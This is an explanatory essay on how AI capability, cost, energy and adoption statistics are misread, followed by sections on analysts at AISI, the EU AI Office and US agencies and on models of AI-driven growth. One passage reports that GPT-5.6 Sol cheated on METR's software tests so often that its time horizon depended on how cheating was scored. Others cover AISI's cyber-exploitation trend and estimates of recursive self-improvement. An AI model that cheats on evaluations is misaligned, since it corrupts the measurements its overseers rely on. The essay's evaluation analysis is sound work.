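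Nathan Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased, so we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He is right that it can't settle that question. He also finds it hard to name anything substantial that the benchmark does show. That is too skeptical, because the growth rate has held up well when people have changed the assumptions.

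One such check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is one pseudonymous blog post, and its author couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Still, the latest model's time horizon, which is usually the headline figure, seems less reliable than the rate of growth.

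Everyday experience is also a misleading measure of AI progress. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) cites a report that OpenAI's improvements increasingly made no difference to the average ChatGPT user, because older models already answered ordinary questions well. Much of the year's progress was in coding agents, which most people never use. Someone who asked AI the same simple questions each month could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that progress had stopped.

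### How ranges disappear

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) wrote that the result had done a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. But the confidence interval, which appeared when readers hovered over the model's dot on METR's chart, was 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little with which to set an upper limit. METR's David Rein insisted on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

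The shortage of suitable tasks was an old problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original test suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. A model with a true success rate of 50% that tries each of those tasks once will solve between four and ten of them about 94% of the time. METR's method also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, which helps, but small differences between models still mean very little.

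Secondary reports sometimes omit an estimate's range even when the source puts it first. METR gave its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as between 75 and 350 minutes, with the central figure of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. In December 2025, Transformer reported METR's figure for the model as 2 hours 53 minutes, "a 4x increase over o1", with no range. Compared with o1's 41 minutes, METR's range implies an increase of between 1.8-fold and 8.5-fold. The true uncertainty about the increase is somewhat smaller because errors tend to affect both models in the same direction.

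Readers can also miss corrections. METR (2026) explained in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Articles and screenshots from before then still show the higher figures. The error was small compared with the 13-fold range for Opus 4.6, but unlike random noise, it made recent progress look faster.

METR's November review of Anthropic went through the same process within days. Infobae reported in its headline that Anthropic's models were advancing at twice their previous speed. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it applied only to well-defined tasks, as Infobae's article goes on to explain. In his newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz bases a "naive extrapolation" on the same result, in which full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop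 better AI systems on their own, may be less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR had found no evidence of major bottlenecks in the coming 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees gave a much larger figure, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Employees' experiments still have to wait for computing power, for example.

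Long extrapolations can be uncertain even if the starting point is sound. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for whether each doubling of the time horizon becomes easier than the last. According to METR, changing that setting alone can move the model's forecast for an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek's technical report stated that its $5.576 million cost figure covered only the final training run. By late January 2025, people were comparing it with the billions that American companies spent in total, including on data centres and staff. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump said the news could be positive, since companies might reach the same solution without spending "billions and billions".

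DeepSeek is still cheaper in a fair comparison, though by much less. At the same $2 an hour, the final run of Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million, or 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. It also used about 11.5 times as much compute, so nearly all of the saving came from using less compute, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. The chips did about the same amount of useful work per hour in both runs.

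Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that month in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars and said DeepSeek's model was roughly on the existing trend of falling costs. Amodei had an interest in the argument, as a competitor who supported export controls, but he at least compared two training runs.

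For export controls, the misreading made compute look less important than it was. If $6 million could pay for everything needed to develop a leading model, limiting China's access to chips would achieve little. But even if the final run is cheap, the developer may need many more chips to find a design that works, and still more to serve its users. The low cost of the run doesn't show that the controls succeeded either, because that depends on what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

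### Energy and water per query

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours of electricity, or ten times as much as a Google search, comes partly from a remark about money. In February 2023, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard search. The researcher Alex de Vries applied that ratio to electricity in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (2023). Google had estimated in 2009 that a search used 0.3 watt-hours, so the ratio implied 3 watt-hours for a chatbot exchange. De Vries also cited an estimate, based on ChatGPT's servers, of 2.9 watt-hours per request, which gave the figure some independent support. In 2024, Goldman Sachs told investors that a ChatGPT query needed nearly ten times as much electricity as a search.

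Josh You of Epoch recalculated the number in February 2025, in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* He assumed that GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote a reply of about 500 tokens. At two FLOP per parameter, this takes 10^14 FLOP, or about one second on an H100 running at 10% of its peak speed. Each chip draws about 1,050 watts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and the building, so the reply uses about 0.3 watt-hours. This was also an estimate, because OpenAI hadn't published the model's size, but it reflected newer chips and more efficient models.

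The companies' later figures were close to Epoch's. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average query without explaining how he calculated it. In August, Google published a method along with its result of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. A median doesn't show how much the heaviest prompts use, and Google's figure didn't cover images or video.

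The lower figure of 0.3 watt-hours per query can now be misread too, because people may apply it to work that is nothing like a short chat. By one estimate, a query with a very long document attached could use about 40 watt-hours. Coding agents may process far more text than that over a day. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher spent an estimated $2,400 a day on them, according to TechRadar. Nobody can reliably convert that spending into electricity use, but 0.3 watt-hours per query would be a poor basis for an estimate.

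A simpler kind of unit error has distorted water figures. In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compared the water use of a planned Google data centre in Chile with that of the local population. The comparison greatly overstated the data centre's relative use, largely because a source had confused litres with cubic metres, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Transformer reported that Hao corrected her numbers after the writer Andy Masley pointed out the problem.

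Even a correct figure per query doesn't show whether AI's total water use is a problem. Transformer also cites a study that put AI's water footprint for 2025 at 312.5 billion to 764.6 billion litres, or up to 0.02% of global freshwater use. The total sounds enormous in litres and tiny as a percentage, but neither figure helps a town decide whether to approve a data centre. The town needs to know how much water that site will draw and how much is available locally.

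### Did 95% of company AI pilots fail?

In August 2025, Fortune ran an article headlined "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing". The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, which works on AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

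The 95% failure figure refers to specialised AI tools built or bought for a particular task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about a quarter succeeded. The figure also excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had put into use successfully.

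The definition of success was demanding and rather vague. Users or executives had to say that the tool had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profits. A tool that saved a little time, or whose benefits nobody had measured, didn't qualify. The sample was also small and not random. Five per cent is fewer than three of the 52 organisations, or fewer than eight of the 153 respondents.

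The authors are partly to blame for the headline, because their summary stated that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" even though they described the numbers as only directionally accurate. Interviews can show that few executives noticed a large benefit, but not that there was none. A failure rate of three in four would still be bad news for companies selling these tools. But it would be weak evidence that AI can't do useful work, since a pilot can also fail because the tool doesn't fit how the company operates.

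### Can producers prevent misreading?

METR has tried to prevent misreadings in several ways. It answers common questions below its chart, first explaining that a time horizon is not how long an AI can act autonomously. It also lists its corrections by date. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put the 16-hour warning in the chart itself. Some people were still alarmed, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, responded with a post called *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

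METR's treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was bolder. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating, so METR (2026) gave all three answers:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

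At 2,000 working hours a year, the top of the middle interval is nearly six years of work. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement, and this time the warning reached readers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the performance numbers "barely usable", and R&D World printed all three values with the widest interval. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also explained that a time horizon doesn't measure continuous running time.

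The contrast with Opus 4.6 suggests that a caveat is more likely to be repeated when it is part of the result than when readers have to look for it. The evidence is thin, though, because all three outlets write for readers interested in technology, and a cheating AI is a good story in its own right. If METR had had only one usable number, it would have found it harder to make the uncertainty the news.

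Experiments in other fields are somewhat encouraging. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested the language of UN climate reports in 24 countries. People's understanding of phrases such as "very likely" was closer to what the scientists intended when the numerical range appeared next to the words. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) that adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, including in a trial on the BBC News website. This may reassure producers who worry that admitting uncertainty will damage their credibility.

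Those experiments tested people who saw the full wording, but many people see AI charts as screenshots on social media. An interval that appears only when someone hovers over a dot will be missing from the screenshot, so the chart should show it by default, along with the success rate, the type of task and the date of the last data point. Fithian recommends presenting time horizons with diagnostic plots, which show whether the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. These plots would help other researchers most, since a journalist is unlikely to print a second, more complicated chart.

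Epoch AI gives each of its data insights a single takeaway so that busy readers can cite it easily, but a takeaway such as "compute doubles every six months" is also easy to repeat without its limits. Adding the period, as in "compute doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2022", takes four more words and shows later readers that the figure may be out of date.

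## Who does this analysis inside government?

Much of a government analyst's job is interpreting published trends, such as explaining METR's chart to a minister who saw it in a newspaper. Several governments also employ people to produce their own trend figures. Governments can sometimes get data that outsiders can't, such as test results for unreleased models.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

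The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the UK's science and technology department. It had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI has tested models since November 2023, but for two years it mostly shared its results with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

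AISI published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the aim was to cut through hype and misinformation. AISI's analysts combined results from more than 30 models and several types of test, including some in which a computer marks the model's answers and others in which people attempt a task with or without AI. In one trial, the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used AI as for those who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. For most tests, the analysts ran each task ten times per model and plotted the best result so far. Models completed fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025.

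AISI warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast". The report doesn't compare named developers, and it leaves out the details of dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate its trends the way they can with Epoch's database.

### How fast is AI improving at hacking?

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) applies METR's time-horizon method to cybersecurity. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, it fitted an exponential curve to the results for the best models at each date.

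In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. In two years, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and nine at the faster one. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

AISI calls the change an acceleration, but the estimates seem to cover different periods. The chart published with the eight-month figure starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure uses data from late 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. The older chart also relied on experts' estimates of how long tasks take, not timed attempts. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from how the doubling times were measured. Still, AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results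 on software tasks since late 2024.

The February estimate was already out of date when AISI published it. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than the trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its test suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, so its published figures understate what they can do.

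These estimates help governments prepare. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on defending themselves. An official deciding how urgently to act could reasonably plan for a doubling time of four or five months. But a 12-hour horizon on these tests doesn't necessarily mean a model can break into a well-defended company, because the tests use simplified systems. AISI says they don't show how models would perform against real defences.

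The UK government also buys analysis. Epoch AI reports a paid consultation with AISI in 2025, in addition to its consultations with the science department in 2024–25. In 2024, AISI funded Epoch to ask AI researchers when AI might automate their work and how to test for it. Commissioning suits one-off questions, but a trend that needs updating with every new model is easier to maintain in-house.

### Analysts at the European Commission

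Besides its study of compute thresholds, the Joint Research Centre has published the *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025), which covers the technology and its economic and social effects. Analysts at the Centre work on evidence for policy and don't supervise companies.

The AI Office puts analysts closer to decisions about particular models. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027, depending on the budget. One profile is for experts in "strategic foresight and quantitative analysis" with skills in forecasting, AI capability and adoption trends, the economics of AI, or modelling how companies respond to rules and competition. Recruits with technical profiles may also evaluate models and help investigate possible violations, so the job could involve much more than forecasting.

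Applicants must be EU citizens, know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job, and pass a selection test. The first contract lasts one year, and the office can extend it to six years in total. The office keeps applications in a database and searches it when a post opens, rather than taking applications for particular vacancies. It may fill fewer posts than planned.

The Commission also gets outside help. The AI Office's technical consultation with Epoch AI in 2026 followed paid consultations in 2025, though Epoch AI doesn't say what the office asked. Independent experts can advise through the Scientific Panel, whose members serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Commission also plans an AI Observatory to track AI trends and assess AI's effects on particular sectors.

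### Has the AI Office solved its hiring problem?

In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the AI Office had more than 125 staff but was struggling to recruit. Its safety unit had attracted some strong candidates. The first was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But the unit had no permanent head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) had reported both vacancies in June 2024.

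Transformer identified several causes. Recent postings offered $55,000 to $120,000 with little tax, which is decent by academic standards but far below what AI companies pay. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule excluded many specialists, and there was pressure to balance nationalities. AISI, by contrast, could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and pay more than usual civil service rates. Most offers in its 2025 job notices were between £65,000 and £145,000, and the jobs required at least a basic security check.

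The adviser's post shows how demanding the requirements could be. The adviser would lead the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) lists conditions including EU citizenship and at least 15 years of professional experience. MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* reports that the Commission looked outside the EU institutions after finding nobody suitable within them.

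Both senior posts are now filled. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the first appointment that December in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The University of Oxford announced the second in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, as the EU began enforcing key parts of the AI Act. The overall staff number comes from a reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

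| | Autumn 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the whole office | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | More than 140 |
| Head of the safety unit | Vacant | Matthieu Delescluse, from January |
| Lead scientific adviser | Vacant | Alessandro Abate |

The office has grown more slowly than it planned, which was to recruit 35 people and reach about 160 staff by the end of 2025. The Commission put the safety unit at more than 40 people, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put it at 36. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people, who may be the contract staff it plans to recruit for 2027.

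Recruiting and keeping specialists remains difficult. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, notes that Delescluse is a career Commission official with no particular background in AI safety. One technical recruit, who had consulted for OpenAI before joining in early 2025, had already left. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Politico that the office needed more resources, competitive salaries and secure contracts. A one-year first contract is unlikely to reassure a specialist who would have to leave a permanent job and move to Brussels.

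### Analysts in the United States

The US government spreads this work across more bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance, which was a useful addition to a debate that had focused on training costs. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as showing that American AI dominates, which gave readers outside the United States reason to wonder how independent it was.

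CAISI's position has since become less secure. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (November 2026) reported that CAISI had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared that it might soften its findings on risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons to suit the technology industry. According to headlines in other language editions, the centre had also stopped publishing reports.

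The Census Bureau measures how many businesses use AI through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides about 1.2 million firms into groups and surveys one group every two weeks. In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), Kathryn Bonney and colleagues reported that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. Analysts on the survey have to write questions that a small restaurant and a software company will understand in the same way, and weight the answers to represent all firms. The Bureau later broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, so joining the old series to the new one produces a jump caused by the change in wording, not by more firms adopting AI.

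Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, use such data to judge how AI might affect employment and productivity. In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (2025), Leland Crane, Michael Green and Paul Soto compared surveys and found that estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from about 5% to 40%. The surveys differed in the firms they covered and the questions they used, so the main lesson was not to rely on a single estimate.

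Congress has three offices of its own, and their analysts do quite different jobs:

- The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and their staff, often in confidence. It also writes background reports, such as *Artificial Intelligence: Overview, Recent Advances, and Considerations for the 119th Congress* (2025), and doesn't recommend policies.
- The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and does make recommendations. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), it found that selected agencies had reported 32 uses of generative AI in 2023 and 282 in 2024.
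- The Congressional Budget Office estimates how economic changes and proposed laws would affect the federal budget. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* (2024) sets out how AI could affect tax revenue and spending, including through economic growth.

These offices need people who can judge other people's estimates more than they need people who can test a model. The posts are generally less open to foreigners than AISI's, because most US federal civil service jobs require citizenship. Work with classified information also requires a security clearance.

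### What insiders gain and give up

The clearest advantage of working at a body like AISI is seeing evidence early. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release and later received a newer version, which completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small company networks, including one that no model had completed before. An outsider who dates progress by public releases would miss an improvement like this until the company or AISI announced it. The analysts also had their 4.7-month estimate in February, three months before the public did.

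Insiders can also influence decisions directly. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director at AISI, and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that within days of arriving he was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. He describes regular access to very senior officials and many cases where technical research informed important policy choices. Much of this happened in private, so readers can't check how much difference it made. Irving was also encouraging people to apply for his job, which he had decided to leave for family reasons.

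Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year, many times the top of the AI Office's salary range. But academics and think tank staff may not have to take a pay cut to work in government. Early in a career, the length of the contract and the quality of the supervision may matter more than salary.

Limits on publication can be a bigger drawback for researchers who want a public record of their work. Most of AISI's early results stayed within government and the companies whose models it tested. An analyst may also have to stop publishing because of a political decision unrelated to the quality of the research, and this is a risk at CAISI now. Someone whose next job will depend on published papers should ask before joining what they will be allowed to publish and who decides.

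Some parts of government are slower than others. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the institute's founders had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Irving found that the bureaucracy decreased over time, because teams that used their freedom to get results were given more of it. The AI Office has stricter rules on hiring and pay, but it has legal powers over companies, which AISI lacks.

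Irving had expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought most of it needed a company's models and computing power. He now calls that view "a bad take". AISI had far more room for independent research than he had assumed, and he thinks some of its work is valuable simply because it is independent. That work could also be done at a nonprofit, and Irving is leaving to start one.

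## How do economists advise on AI, growth and jobs?

The Congressional Budget Office has to assume a rate of productivity growth to project tax revenue, and AI makes that rate much harder to choose. Some economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. Others think it could push economic growth above 20% a year, which would make the economy six times as large over the same period. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* points out that governments make assumptions about the future whenever they write a budget or a pension rule, whether they realise it or not. If a government borrows because it expects an AI boom, it will still owe the money if the boom doesn't happen.

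The economists at both ends of the debate are competent and mostly use standard tools. They disagree about how much human work AI will be able to do and how soon.

### A calculation that gives less than 1%

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He uses a task-based model, which treats jobs as bundles of tasks and asks which of them machines take over. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) is roughly:

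productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, an older result about how savings in one part of an economy add up across the whole.

Acemoglu bases each input on earlier studies. About 20% of US tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up a lot. He assumes that businesses will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, so the share of tasks affected is 4.6%. He averages the results of two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, to estimate a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. He then lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the tasks in the experiments were easy to learn and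 had clear measures of success, while many others depend on context.

Several assumptions lower the estimate. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which may not carry over to language models. The calculation leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery, which Acemoglu thinks are unlikely to matter much within ten years. The formula works best for small changes. Most importantly, the share of exposed tasks comes from ratings of what GPT-4-era systems could do. METR put GPT-4's time horizon at under four minutes, compared with about a working week for the best models in late 2026.

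An economist can accept Acemoglu's method and still reach a much higher number. If businesses used AI for every exposed task and saved twice as much on each as he assumes, the gain would be 20% × 29%, or about 5.8%, nearly nine times his figure. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with an adoption timeline taken from earlier technologies, and projects that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035. Acemoglu's 0.66% is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 would do if businesses adopted it slowly, but it is little help in predicting what much better AI would do.

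### A model with growth above 20%

Epoch AI's growth model, GATE, lets AI improve as people invest in it. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop with four steps:

1. Investors pay for chips, data centres and research.
2. The extra computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI and allow more copies of it to run.
3. AI takes over more tasks, so the economy produces more.
4. Some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and the loop starts again.

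This can produce very fast growth mainly because people can build more AI workers but can't quickly produce more human ones. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the argument in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, before GATE existed. In standard growth models, doubling both workers and machines doubles output, and new ideas increase it further. Human population growth limits this today. If chips could do the work of people, the workforce would grow as fast as factories could make chips. Erdil and Besiroglu also considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that nobody should be highly confident in it.

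Economists usually define explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the GATE model's default settings produce that rate once AI can do about 50% to 70% of economically useful tasks. Growth may exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose a task can't move to another. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peaks.

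Potlogea and Ho don't believe GATE's dates. The default simulation has the world economy growing 23% a year in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible". It also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. GATE calculates how much a planner would invest to maximise people's long-run consumption, so one interpretation is that the real world invests too little. Potlogea and Ho take that possibility seriously, but they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves a lot of weight, since GATE doesn't model competition between companies or the delay while businesses learn to use AI, and it doesn't treat robots separately.

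Potlogea and Ho write that Epoch's team calibrated GATE with the available evidence and expert opinion, while Epoch AI's report on 2025 lists calibrating it with real-world data as further work. Both can be true, because *GATE* warns that there is very little evidence for many of the most important settings, including how much computing power full automation would take. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised it as a rich framework for connecting AI with investment. A finance ministry could use it to see which assumptions lead to very fast growth, but shouldn't put its growth rates in a budget.

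### Do the slowest tasks hold back growth?

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, has long argued that growth depends on essential tasks that are hard to improve. If software became free and unlimited, people would still need houses, meals and medical care, and the economy would grow only modestly. Economists call this a weak-link or bottleneck argument. They call the related rise in the cost of hard-to-automate work a Baumol effect.

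GATE includes bottlenecks, through a number called ρ (rho) that sets how badly a shortage of one task limits the value of the others. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the bottleneck. Suppose that AI does a fraction *f* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and that everyone who used to do them moves to the remaining tasks. In the standard formula for combining tasks, the total amount of useful work then rises by a factor of:

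(1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1)

| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | GATE's default, ρ = −0.65 | Stronger bottlenecks, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times as much work | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6 times |

The table supports both sides. As Jones argues, even an infinite supply of AI labour produces a limited gain as long as people have to do some of the tasks. But the limit rises steeply as AI takes on more tasks, and it disappears near full automation.

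The speed of the change matters as much as its size. A 2.5-fold increase over five years is growth of about 20% a year, but over 30 years it is about 3% a year, which few people would call explosive. Someone who expects AI to take over office work in a few years and plumbing decades later can therefore accept Jones's argument and still predict a short burst of very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho found that much stronger bottlenecks usually didn't prevent the growth surge in GATE. But that result depends on the model's assumption that more computing power eventually automates every kind of task, so it is weaker evidence about physical work.

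### Can AI research feed on itself?

Growth could also accelerate if AI speeds up AI research, because better AI would then arrive sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress even if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition is a product of three effects:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

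Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research, for example, is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% increase in research effort. If the product of the effects is above one, each improvement helps produce a proportionally larger one. If it is below one, progress slows unless companies keep adding people and chips.

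Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared, so the loop is roughly 60% as strong as it needs to be. Compounded over 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, a 9% gain would make research 5.6 times as productive, and a 15% gain would make it 16 times as productive.

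This is not strong evidence that an acceleration is far away. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising. It relies on reports of how much faster engineers work, and METR considered similar reports from Anthropic's staff very weak evidence. The companies have published nothing on how much computing power they use to run AI researchers, an input the calculation needs.

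Jones's argument applies to AI research too. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one of them. The total falls by at most half, however good AI gets at that step, so progress could come in a spurt and then stop. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, which are easy to test, without becoming much better at running a hospital. AI research would then speed up while the wider economy barely changed. But companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more chips, which strengthens the feedback loop.

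The 15% threshold is more useful to a government than a debate about whether self-improvement has "begun", because officials can ask companies for the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could safely publish, such as research spending split between people, experiments and AI labour.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

Growth forecasts depend on what AI may do later, but employment studies can use records of what has already happened. The most influential of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), comes from Stanford. It updates a 2025 paper with data up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States.

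The researchers followed a fixed group of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people in a typical month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, mostly using ratings of how many of a job's tasks a language model could speed up. They then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

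Total employment at these firms still rose by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the data shows no mass job loss. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs weren't leaving faster. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, according to Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

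By the new measure, the gap grew by four points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The 2025 paper's headline figure was 13%, but part of the six-point difference comes from a change of method. The 13% figure is adjusted for events at each firm, such as a wave of layoffs, and the 19% figure isn't.

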